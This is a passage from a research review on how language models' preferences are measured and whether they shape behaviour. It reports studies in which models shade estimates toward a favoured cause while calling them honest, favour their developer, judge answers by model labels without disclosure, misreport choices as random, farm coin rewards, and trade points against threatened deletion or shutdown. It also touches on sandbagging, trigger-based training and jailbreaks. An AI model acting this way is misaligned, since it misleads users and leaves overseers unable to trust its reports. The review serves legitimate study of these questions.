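Wang and colleagues also report that more capable models choose more coherently. On the questions, the share of preference cycles fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this trend reflected position bias, which was extreme in several models. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by 964 points. When the researchers left out models with a strong bias, the correlation on the questions weakened slightly to −0.60, but on the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42). A model with cycles is incoherent whatever the cause, as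 the researchers reply, but a model that gets better at ignoring the order of its options hasn't necessarily acquired more orderly preferences among the options themselves.

Anthropic runs preference tests on its models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences on five dimensions of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Wang and colleagues' own question experiment covers helpfulness and harmlessness for models from all ten providers. Questions that allow a very helpful answer gained 204 points, and questions with a high risk of harm lost 120. Assistant training should produce such preferences, so they are less puzzling than the avoidance of dull lists.

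### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung compared models' stated preferences with their choices. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about or work on, and collected 100 answers to each of three prompts. The answers from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were mostly about consciousness and understanding, while those from Sonnet 3.7 were mostly about AI, creativity and language.

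The researchers then put each model in a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from imaginary users. The letters in one room were about the model's stated interests. The other three rooms had letters with coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism that belittled the model. After a tour with previews of every letter, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. It had to reply to each letter it read, so its choices determined what work it did.

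Each model had ten sessions without coins and ten in each of two conditions with coins. In the first condition, the model received 200 coins after the fourth letter and had to pay to enter a room. The room with the preferred subjects cost 20 coins, and the room with criticism cost 2. In the second, the model earned coins for entering a room: 20 for the room with criticism and 2 for the one with the preferred subjects. The coding and repetitive rooms each cost 10 coins in the first condition and earned the model 10 in the second.

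The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its preferred room. Choosing rooms at random would give 25%.

| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly read about what they had said interested them. Opus 4 went first to the room with that material in nine of ten sessions, and Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. Sonnet 3.7 had also named favourite subjects, but it spread its reading almost evenly. The results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are good evidence that their stated interests predict what they choose to read. They don't show that the interests are specific to each model, because most models might prefer letters on consciousness to coding problems and insults. Giving Opus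 4 the letters written for Sonnet 3.7 would be a useful control.

The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of 25% is impressive when the preferred room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one, because people usually buy much less of something when its price rises. But the model paid only to enter the room, and could then read as many letters as it liked. The budget hardly constrained Opus 4 either, since it had an average of 154 of its 200 coins left at the end of the eight sessions with a recorded balance. The share also includes the first four letters in each session, which were free.

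Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of money when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 didn't account for the fact that one fee covered every letter in a room. Sonnet 4 also got stuck repeating actions in many of these sessions. Its drop from 55% to 28% may therefore be due more to these errors than to a weak preference.

When rooms paid coins, all three models could earn them by walking in and out of the criticism room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 did this for most of its sessions and collected an average of 1,150 coins. In one session, Opus 4 stayed in the hallway after writing that it must "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins". A model can write about temptation because it fits a story with coins and insults, so this remark is not clear evidence of inner conflict.

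The researchers acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for. A model might reasonably have assumed that it should collect as many as possible, as games with coins usually require. If so, it moved to the critical room because of a guess about its task, and we can't infer that it valued coins more than conversation. A better test would charge for each letter, give the coins a use, and make them scarce enough that reading more of one kind meant reading less of another. Raising the price in small steps would then show how much a model gives up before it changes rooms.

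### Points against threats

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) uses a simple game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and has the goal of getting as many as possible. With no penalty attached, each of the nine models tested picked 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then warned the models that picking 3 would also cause them pain, and tested whether they gave up points as the threatened pain became more intense.

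One risk of this design is that a model may respond to single words. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) note in *Beyond Mimicry* that some models in the earlier experiment treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". In their own experiment, they replaced pain with penalties that an AI system could in principle face: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. They tested eight models with each penalty or reward at 11 levels, from 0 (none) to 10, and ran each level 50 times.

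For each of the 48 combinations of model and stimulus, they fitted a logistic curve to the chance of picking 3:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × level.

The model is equally likely to take the points or give them up when the level is −β₀/β₁, which the researchers call the switching point. For the threat of deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at level 4.5. It took the points when the stated chance of deletion was 40% and gave them up at 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 switched at level 0.5, so any stated chance of deletion made it give up the maximum.

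Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that only five of the 48 combinations (10.4%) showed meaningful coherence and that 26 showed no trade-off. Five is probably too low, because a model's choices had to move in the same direction at all ten steps to count as coherent. Suppose a model's true chance of picking 3 is 60% at one level and 55% at the next. With 50 runs at each level, the results will come out in the wrong order about one time in four, which alone can disqualify the model. When capabilities were at stake, Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it, but this counted as a "weak" trade-off because the change wasn't perfectly steady.

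The absence of a trade-off doesn't show that a model has no preferences either. The researchers told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and those that always picked 3 followed that instruction. These models may also have had no reason to believe the threat. The researchers couldn't shut down or delete a commercial model, or give it free time, which they list as a limitation.

Opus 4.1's choices are especially hard to explain as a wish to go on existing. It gave up points when faced with a 10% chance of deletion but took them when the penalty was the longest shutdown imaginable. Perhaps it treated shutdown as reversible, or perhaps its training had made it cautious about the word "deleted". The only combination of model and penalty to earn the top rating was Gemini 2.5 Pro with restricted capabilities, but the prompt was inconsistent. It described the penalty as losing capabilities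 such as web search but defined the scale by the length of a shutdown, so the model's answers may mix the two penalties.

A model might also avoid deletion because a deleted player can't score again. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against the explanation. GPT-5's reluctance to lose capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as partial support for the explanation. But they ran this version only 10 times per level instead of 50, and GPT-5's slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16. With so few runs, even an unchanged slope would probably have just missed significance.

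A model can also make orderly trade-offs when nothing real is at stake. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI assistants as exploitative. In a game with imaginary money, these copies sent an average of $0.08 of their $10 to a person with a record of keeping what others sent, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Their choices fit a consistent story about distrust. A model's response to threatened deletion could likewise follow from the story in the prompt, whether or not the model is averse to deletion.

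### Leaving the conversation

Developers can give a model a real exit more easily than they can make a threat of deletion real, because they only need to end the chat. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied how often models leave, which they call bailing. They offered the exit as a tool the model could call, a phrase it could write, or a direct question about whether it wanted to continue or leave. They replayed real conversations between users and ChatGPT models, and had three open models respond to each user message.

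The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the kind of exit. The researchers think these figures are too high. Models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The researchers also estimate that 22% of the exits in response to the direct question were false. After correcting for both, they estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

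The form of the exit affects how often a model leaves. A model learns about a tool or phrase for leaving at the start of the conversation and may lose track of it as the conversation gets longer. A direct question reminds the model at every turn that it can leave, and the order in which the question mentions staying and leaving also affects the answer. So a model has no single rate of wanting to leave for these methods to measure. At most, researchers can compare models or situations using the same exit with the same wording.

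Some of the situations that led to exits were predictable, such as abuse and harmful requests. Less predictably, Qwen2.5 7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and models also left when a user insisted on playing the assistant. Ensign and colleagues turned these situations into a test set, BailBench, with ten opening messages in each of 163 categories. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models.

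A model that leaves a conversation when someone asks for help with a crime may only be refusing in another way. To test this, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks made two small Qwen models refuse less often but leave more often. The researchers estimate that the jailbroken models both complied and left in up to 34% of their responses to BailBench.

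That estimate is uncertain because a model that leaves often writes nothing else, so the researchers couldn't observe whether it would have complied. For each message, they multiplied the chance of an exit by the chance of no refusal in a separate run. If a model refuses half the time and would leave in exactly those cases, the true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but the product is 25%. The two rates moved in opposite directions, which is better evidence that leaving and refusing are different things. The kind of exit mattered here too. In versions of Qwen3 8B modified to remove the tendency to refuse, some kinds of exit became much more common, but two of the three versions left less often when asked directly.

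Leaving had little effect in these experiments, because the conversations had ended long before and each fixed transcript gave the model one reply at a time whether it stayed or left. In products, leaving does end the conversation, but the rules for leaving make the exit rate hard to interpret. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had instructions to end tense conversations, so its exits mostly show that it followed them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool that closes a conversation for good. Ensign and colleagues report that the tool's instructions let the model use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide. Under such rules, a low exit rate is not evidence that the model rarely prefers to leave.

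### Whether the work costs anything

The choice to sort names is the most clearly binding one in these experiments, because the model then does the sorting. But the model may be indifferent to sorting another 80 names. If so, having to sort them gives it no more reason to choose truthfully than a question about an imaginary car would.

Wang and colleagues reply by comparing the task to a payment. They also argue that the model's choice has real consequences for the model, and that it knows about them. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, so the rejected task doesn't have to be unpleasant.

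Their main findings hold under this definition, but it can't support the claim that a model chooses more truthfully when it has to do the work than when the choice is hypothetical. That claim depends on the model caring which task it gets, and the experiments can't establish that it does, because every choice in them came with the work attached. Researchers could offer the same pairs twice, once with the work and once without. If the picks differed, the requirement to do the work would evidently matter. If they were the same, the model might be answering truthfully both times, or the work might make no difference to it.

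Researchers could also test what a model will give up to get something else. A model could choose between sorting 160 names and then answering a question it likes, and sorting 80 names and then answering one it usually avoids. Researchers could vary the lengths of the lists to find out how many extra names it accepts for a better question. If that number stayed stable across different questions and wordings, the model would be making a consistent trade-off between the amount of sorting and the question it gets.

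## Whether measured preferences affect other work

A model that sorts extra names to get a better question is still choosing between options a researcher has given it. Usually, though, someone asks an assistant for something like an essay or an estimate, and its preferences matter to that person only if they change what it produces. **Transfer** means that a preference measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another. To test for it, researchers establish that a model ranks A above B, give it a different job in which A or B is at stake, and check whether the work changes.

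This matters for safety partly because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill from its testers. A model could sandbag to pursue its own preferences only if those preferences affected its work.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how each of five frontier models from two unnamed companies ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. The models compared every pair of recipients and also ranked 36 of them in a single reply. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

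In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice followed their own rankings almost perfectly (ρ = 0.94 to 0.98). When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are very high, but asking a model which charity it recommends is close to asking which it prefers. A model that judges one charity more effective than another will both prefer it and recommend it, with or without a motive to direct money to it. The user also called the decision subjective, which Slama and colleagues admit may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

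Models often declined to give donation advice, so the software repeated each question until it got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when a question involved recipients they ranked low (ρ = 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They called donating a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about their favourite recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the recipients they liked least, where they often claimed to be neutral instead. A user who received one such refusal could not tell that it depended on the recipient. The cause may be controversy rather than dislike, since a controversial recipient could get both a low rank and a cautious reply.

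Slama and colleagues then tested whether preferences affect how well a model works. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the models that correct answers would win a donation for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher. A third showed the opposite pattern, but it was statistically significant in only one of two sets of questions. The remaining two models showed no clear relationship. The positive effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

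On longer tasks that required tools, none of the models did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and Cybench, which tests computer security skills. This part of the study could only have detected a large effect and would have missed one as small as the effect on BoolQ. Each model made 1,325 attempts at GAIA tasks for each group of recipients, and 400 at Cybench tasks. Even if every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points for GAIA and seven for Cybench, assuming success rates near 50%.

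### Rewards that don't improve the writing

Zhou and Ackerman used tasks where quality can vary more. Seven models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund something if the model's entry won. For instance, a winning essay on bike lanes might pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas.

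The researchers gave each model the same writing task twice, once with a reward from the top third of the outcome ranking they had fitted for that model and once with a reward from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the rewards, and read each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they preferred the version in the left-hand column, leaving out ties.

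| Version tested | Compared with | Judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to try harder | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The reward made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Pleading with the models to try harder, however, improved the judged quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The reward's lack of reliable effect therefore wasn't because the models were already writing as well as they could, or because the judges couldn't recognise better writing. The plea also made the essays 17 words longer on average and the failure reports 66 words longer, while a better reward added 0.3 and 1.6 words.

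The models evidently read the sentence about funding and could respond to it, because their work got worse when the sentence named a harmful cause, such as developing biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. This was true even after the researchers removed refusals.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger gaps between the two rewards did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. High-ranked rewards also failed to beat an ordinary prompt that offered funding for a children's hospital, even though that prompt had left plenty of room for the plea to improve the work. They call this a utility-behaviour gap, meaning that a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself give a model an incentive to work for them.

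The result doesn't rule out a very small effect, since the interval extends to 53.6%. Models may also respond to harmful causes because developers trained them to, in which case they might not respond to milder differences between rewards. And the models may not have believed in the sponsor, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same experiments, reports that they rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning and more often took the competition at face value.

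The post also reports one exception, which is that models did better work for the high-ranked reward when the differences in utility were largest, but only if the rewards were political policies. This was apparently because they did worse work for policies they ranked very low, much as they did for harmful causes. High-ranked policies didn't improve their work compared with no stated reward.

The post concludes that we should assume language models don't have desires until there is evidence that they do. This conclusion goes further than the experiment, which tested only whether a reward makes a model write better. A model could also act on a preference by changing what it says.

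### Answers that lean towards a preference

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Value Leakage* by changing one detail in a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. They call it value leakage when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes, and covert value leakage when the model doesn't disclose the influence.

In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend: if the estimate is above a certain threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates that do so, the bias is

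2(p − 0.5).

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, 0.16, so 58% of its estimates favoured the good cause.

The models' reasoning shows how a preference can affect an estimate. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model started at 54 million, then lowered its guess for the number of spots on each giraffe until the estimate reached 36 million. On the way, it called 48 million its "honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Qwen3.6, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for the side that would help the good cause.

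You can't tell from one estimate whether the bet influenced it, but you can work out from many how many denials must be false. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. Unbiased estimates would split evenly, so the 10 on the other side are matched by 10 unbiased ones on the good side, and the remaining 80 are biased. If 30 of the estimates on the good side come with an admission of bias and 20 with a warning about possible bias, 40 come with neither. At most 10 of those are unbiased, so at least 30 are biased. Betley and colleagues used this method, which gives the models the benefit of the doubt, and still found that many of the Claude models' biased estimates came with claims that they were accurate and unaffected by the bet.

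The estimates were biased even though the user had asked for accuracy. Part of the bias could come from a wish to please the user, since most people would rather give to a good cause. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models still leaned towards letting the user pick, but less strongly than in the original bet.

Other experiments tested whether models favour the companies that make them. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. Mentioning an investment might have changed how the models interpreted the question, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a question about the whole industry that mentioned a company only in passing. GPT models showed no such bias on these questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro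 leaned slightly against Google.

The bias can also affect which facts a model presents. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a duller one and asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how people can make their own jobs more interesting in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user already worked there. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving when Anthropic had made the offer. Every paper in such a list could be real and every summary defensible, so a user would have trouble noticing the bias.

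Coding agents showed a similar tendency when they graded other models' work. Betley and colleagues gave the agents four answers to each question, all written by the same model but labelled with the names of different ones. Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 more often than those labelled GPT-4o (37% to 26% on a set of mathematical proofs). Codex, OpenAI's agent, favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday requests but not on proofs. Neither agent mentioned the labels to the user in any of the runs the researchers checked. Claude Code stopped favouring labels when told to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment, but Codex didn't stop until the researchers named the permitted columns.

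These company experiments show hidden influences on answers, but they are weaker evidence that measured preferences affect other work. The researchers inferred that Claude favours Anthropic from the same answers that this preference is supposed to explain. A better test measures the preference separately, as the researchers did in an experiment on leisure.

Each model first rated 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a group of friends asked it to choose between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 chose activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it. Giving the model a clock to use as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model used the clock every time, but often decided what the reading meant after seeing it. With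 a tool that flipped a coin, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the same with a choice between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and going to a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. It followed the rule based on an even number on the clock when that favoured the mountain, but switched to another rule when the first would have sent the friends to the nightclub, so it chose the mountain both times.

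The models may have been trying to choose what was best for the friends. Their ratings of what would be good for users correlated highly with their own preferences, and although the preferences usually predicted the choices better, Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out this explanation. Even if it is correct, most of the models were wrong to call the result random. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, however, showed no significant bias in this experiment when they reasoned at the maximum setting.

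### Persistence and reported motivation

So far, the preferences that affected models' answers have had little effect on their effort. *Value Leakage* reports a partial exception from a small exploratory experiment. The researchers told models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted their attempts before they gave up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

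The correlations for GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be due to chance, because there were only about 15 recipients for each model. Caution may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that doubts whether a payment is appropriate has a good reason to stop and ask. The researchers removed outright refusals, but a model can have doubts without refusing. Opus 4.8 and Gemini tried to make the payment most often when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers had also tested the recipients these models chose.

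In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a broader link between the motivation models report and the work they do. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, rated their motivation to do more than 1,300 tasks, from writing code to counting to a billion. Higher ratings correlated with better work as scored by another language model (r = 0.33), more apparent effort (0.31) and slightly longer replies (0.18). When models chose between two tasks, the one they chose had a rating 12 points higher on average. The prompt told the models to do the task they chose, but the researchers stopped them before they began.

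These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare different tasks. No model can count to a billion in one reply, so a low rating for that task may reflect an expectation of failure rather than a preference. The blog post on desires raises the same objection and notes that its own experiments kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

In part of their study, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence of encouragement or discouragement to the prompt. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation, but it affected their work less reliably. Attempts to motivate the models improved their work only in some cases, while telling them that the task was futile or meaningless reliably made it worse. But the futility prompt said that there was "no point in trying hard", which a model might treat as an instruction. The reward contained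 no such instruction, so it is closer to the incentives that Zhou and Ackerman tested.

### Measured preferences in games

A preference can affect the outcome of a strategic game without any change in effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared choices in standard economic tests with play in three games. In one, players can pay into a common fund. In another, they must contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. Three models, including Gemma 4 31B, played against a partner whose rule the prompt described.

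The researchers described the models' preferences with a utility function. If X is what the model earns, Y what its partner earns and E the effect on the environment, the function is proportional to

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE.

Here m is the weight on earnings, a the share of that weight given to the partner, q the dislike of inequality and e the weight on the environment. For a simple case, set q and e to zero, and suppose that each token paid into the common fund returns 0.4 to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Paying in a token costs the model 0.6 on balance, so it should contribute if

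0.8a > 0.6(1 − a),

which is true when a is above 0.43. If the economic tests put a model's altruism at 0.5 and it keeps its tokens in the game, then either the measured preference hasn't transferred or something else got in the way.

To allow for the second possibility, Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead a model plans, how often it repeats its last move and how often it chooses at random. They found that preferences measured in 15 economic tests did not consistently predict play, but a description fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others. Part of what carried over may have been habits of play rather than values, since the description included both.

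The fault may lie in measuring broad traits rather than in elicitation in general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too, and proposes asking models whether they intend to do the specific thing. Likewise, a test of general altruism predicts only roughly how many tokens a model will contribute to a particular fund.

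### Settling an outcome or working for it

Together, these experiments suggest that a model's preferences tend to show when its answer settles the outcome, such as when it names a charity or picks a hike. They rarely seem to show when the model would have to work harder to bring the outcome about, such as by writing a better essay to win a competition and save pandas.

The bet about giraffe spots may be a more sensitive test than the writing experiment, but the effects differ too much in size for that to be the whole explanation. The bet's threshold lies in the middle of the model's usual estimates, where even a slight push moves many of them to the other side. But if the estimates follow a bell curve, getting 90% of them onto the good side takes a shift of 1.28 standard deviations. In the writing experiment, a win rate of 53.6%, the top of the interval, corresponds to a difference in judged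 quality of only about 0.13 standard deviations under the formula behind the fitted utilities. The plea to try harder produced a difference of about 1.03 standard deviations.

The two experiments mostly used different models, which could explain some of the contrast. However, Kimi K2.5 was tested in both. It was biased in the bet, but high-ranked rewards did not reliably improve its writing.

The games don't fit the simple version of this hypothesis, because a player's move directly affects what both players earn, yet the measured preferences often failed to predict that move. The economic tests measured general attitudes, while rankings of charities predicted advice about those same charities and ratings of activities predicted choices among those same activities. Perhaps a preference has to concern the specific thing at stake, but that can't be enough on its own, since Zhou and Ackerman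 offered their models outcomes from the same rankings. A preference may be most likely to show when it concerns the thing at stake and the model can settle the outcome directly.

The money transfer is a harder case. Repeated attempts look like effort, but after each failure the model also decides whether to try again or stop. A preference could affect these decisions without making the model any better at the work between them. Much of an agent's work consists of such decisions, for instance whether to run another search or accept a result that looks good enough.

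Harmful causes, very unpopular policies and claims that a task was futile all made work worse, but promised rewards seldom made it better. Assistant training may explain this, because a model that already tries to do well for every user has little room to do better for a favourite cause. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even a strong plea to try harder didn't raise scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming. A preference could still lower scores on such tests. Sandbagging means lowering performance, so the finding that rewards seldom improved essays gives only limited reassurance about it.

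Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for their weak results on performance. Training to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the work, or the preferences may be shallow associations that were never likely to affect it. If training suppresses them, they could reappear in a model with weaker training or in a situation where being helpful is less clearly the goal. Comparing copies of a model with more and less of this training could help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

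### An experiment that would decide it

A better test would use the same model, questions and recipients throughout, and change only how the answer affects the donation. Researchers could choose two charities that the model ranks far apart, and estimation questions that take some work but have known answers. They should actually make the donations, so that the prompt is true.

In a threshold version, the model's favourite charity would receive money if the estimate fell above a set number in half the trials, and below it in the other half. In an accuracy version, a single named charity would receive money only if the estimate came within 10% of the true answer, and the model would have a fixed number of searches. A persistence version would use the same accuracy rule but set no limit on searches.

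The accuracy version would need controls like those Zhou and Ackerman used. Researchers should check that a plea to try harder improves the estimates, because otherwise a preference would have no room to improve them. Trials without a charity would show whether a favourite charity raises accuracy or a disliked one lowers it. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a second model that ranks the two charities in the opposite order. If both models made more accurate estimates for the same charity, its general appeal would explain the result better than either model's ranking.

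Detecting small effects would require many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 53%, researchers would need about 4,350 independent answers for each charity. That is a lot for long agent tasks, but feasible for short questions.

The hypothesis predicts that the favourite charity will win more often in the threshold version, but that accuracy will not rise for it in the accuracy version. If accuracy does rise for the favourite, preferences can raise effort, and the writing tasks or rewards used so far were unsuitable for showing it. If neither version shows a difference, the bias in the giraffe bet may have depended on the words "good cause" and "bad cause". If the model searches longer for its favourite but does no better with a fixed number of searches, its preferences affect when it stops working. A user could then get a less thorough result for a cause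 the model likes less, even though it did each step equally well.

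## Preferences trained in on purpose or read from activations

If a model says it likes one thing and chooses another, its outputs alone don't show which is the better guide to its preferences. To learn more, researchers in some experiments train a preference into a model, so they know the correct answer before they ask about it. In others, they examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving a text and producing a reply. They can also change those numbers to see whether the model's choices change.

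### Teaching a model to take risks

In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on new examples) using risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The examples never labelled these choices as risky. Yet when the researchers asked a fine-tuned model about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it output "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code could likewise output "The code I write is insecure".

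Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open models, using questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Every response from the risk-taking model matched its training, as did 85% of responses from the model that wrote insecure code. They got this result with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in just one layer of the network.

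Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple reason why so little is enough. In Gemma 3 12B, the adapter added numbers to the activations in almost the same proportions whatever the text was about. When the researchers instead trained a **steering vector**, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, it also produced both the choices and the matching self-description. For a model trained to play safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers suggest that the network already represents concepts such as risk, and that training pushes it towards one of them, affecting everything that draws on that concept.

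On this account, the self-report is accurate because it has the same cause as the choices, and the model needn't have examined its choices. The answer may not be specifically about the model. If the vector makes answers about risk more likely whatever the question, the model might also describe its user as a risk-taker. Researchers could check by asking the model to describe a friend or a typical assistant.

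Conditional tendencies are harder for a model to report. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma learned this almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley's team had obtained better results, so models don't always fail at this.

### Reporting a set of weights

A model can guess "risk" or "safety" correctly half the time. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that are much harder to guess. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The chooser took the option with the higher score,

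U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where w is an attribute's weight and x is its value on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 50 for natural light, and the condos are otherwise equal. A dark condo with low ceilings (0.2 for light, 0.1 for height) scores 10 − 8 = 2. A bright one with high ceilings (0.8 for light, 0.9 for height) scores 40 − 72 = −32. Macbeth chooses the dark one, which you wouldn't predict from common sense.

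The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the characters' weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The table shows the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
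|---|---|---|
| Installed weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is a control for guessing. The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, gave answers almost uncorrelated with the installed weights. The fine-tuned models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own earlier choices, because each conversation started afresh. But their reports were far from complete. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%.

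The researchers trained the models to report by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half, so memorised answers can't explain the improvement. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom no preferences had been trained in. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

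Part of that gain may come from learning how to use the scale. A model that always picks quiet condos might rate noise at +80 because noise matters to the choice, when the correct answer is −80. A model that knows what most people want from a breakfast cereal may also choose and report accordingly, without any special access to how it chooses. The random weights rule out such general knowledge as an explanation for the installed preferences, but not for the new characters.

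Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning might have taught the models to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe that way of choosing.

### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

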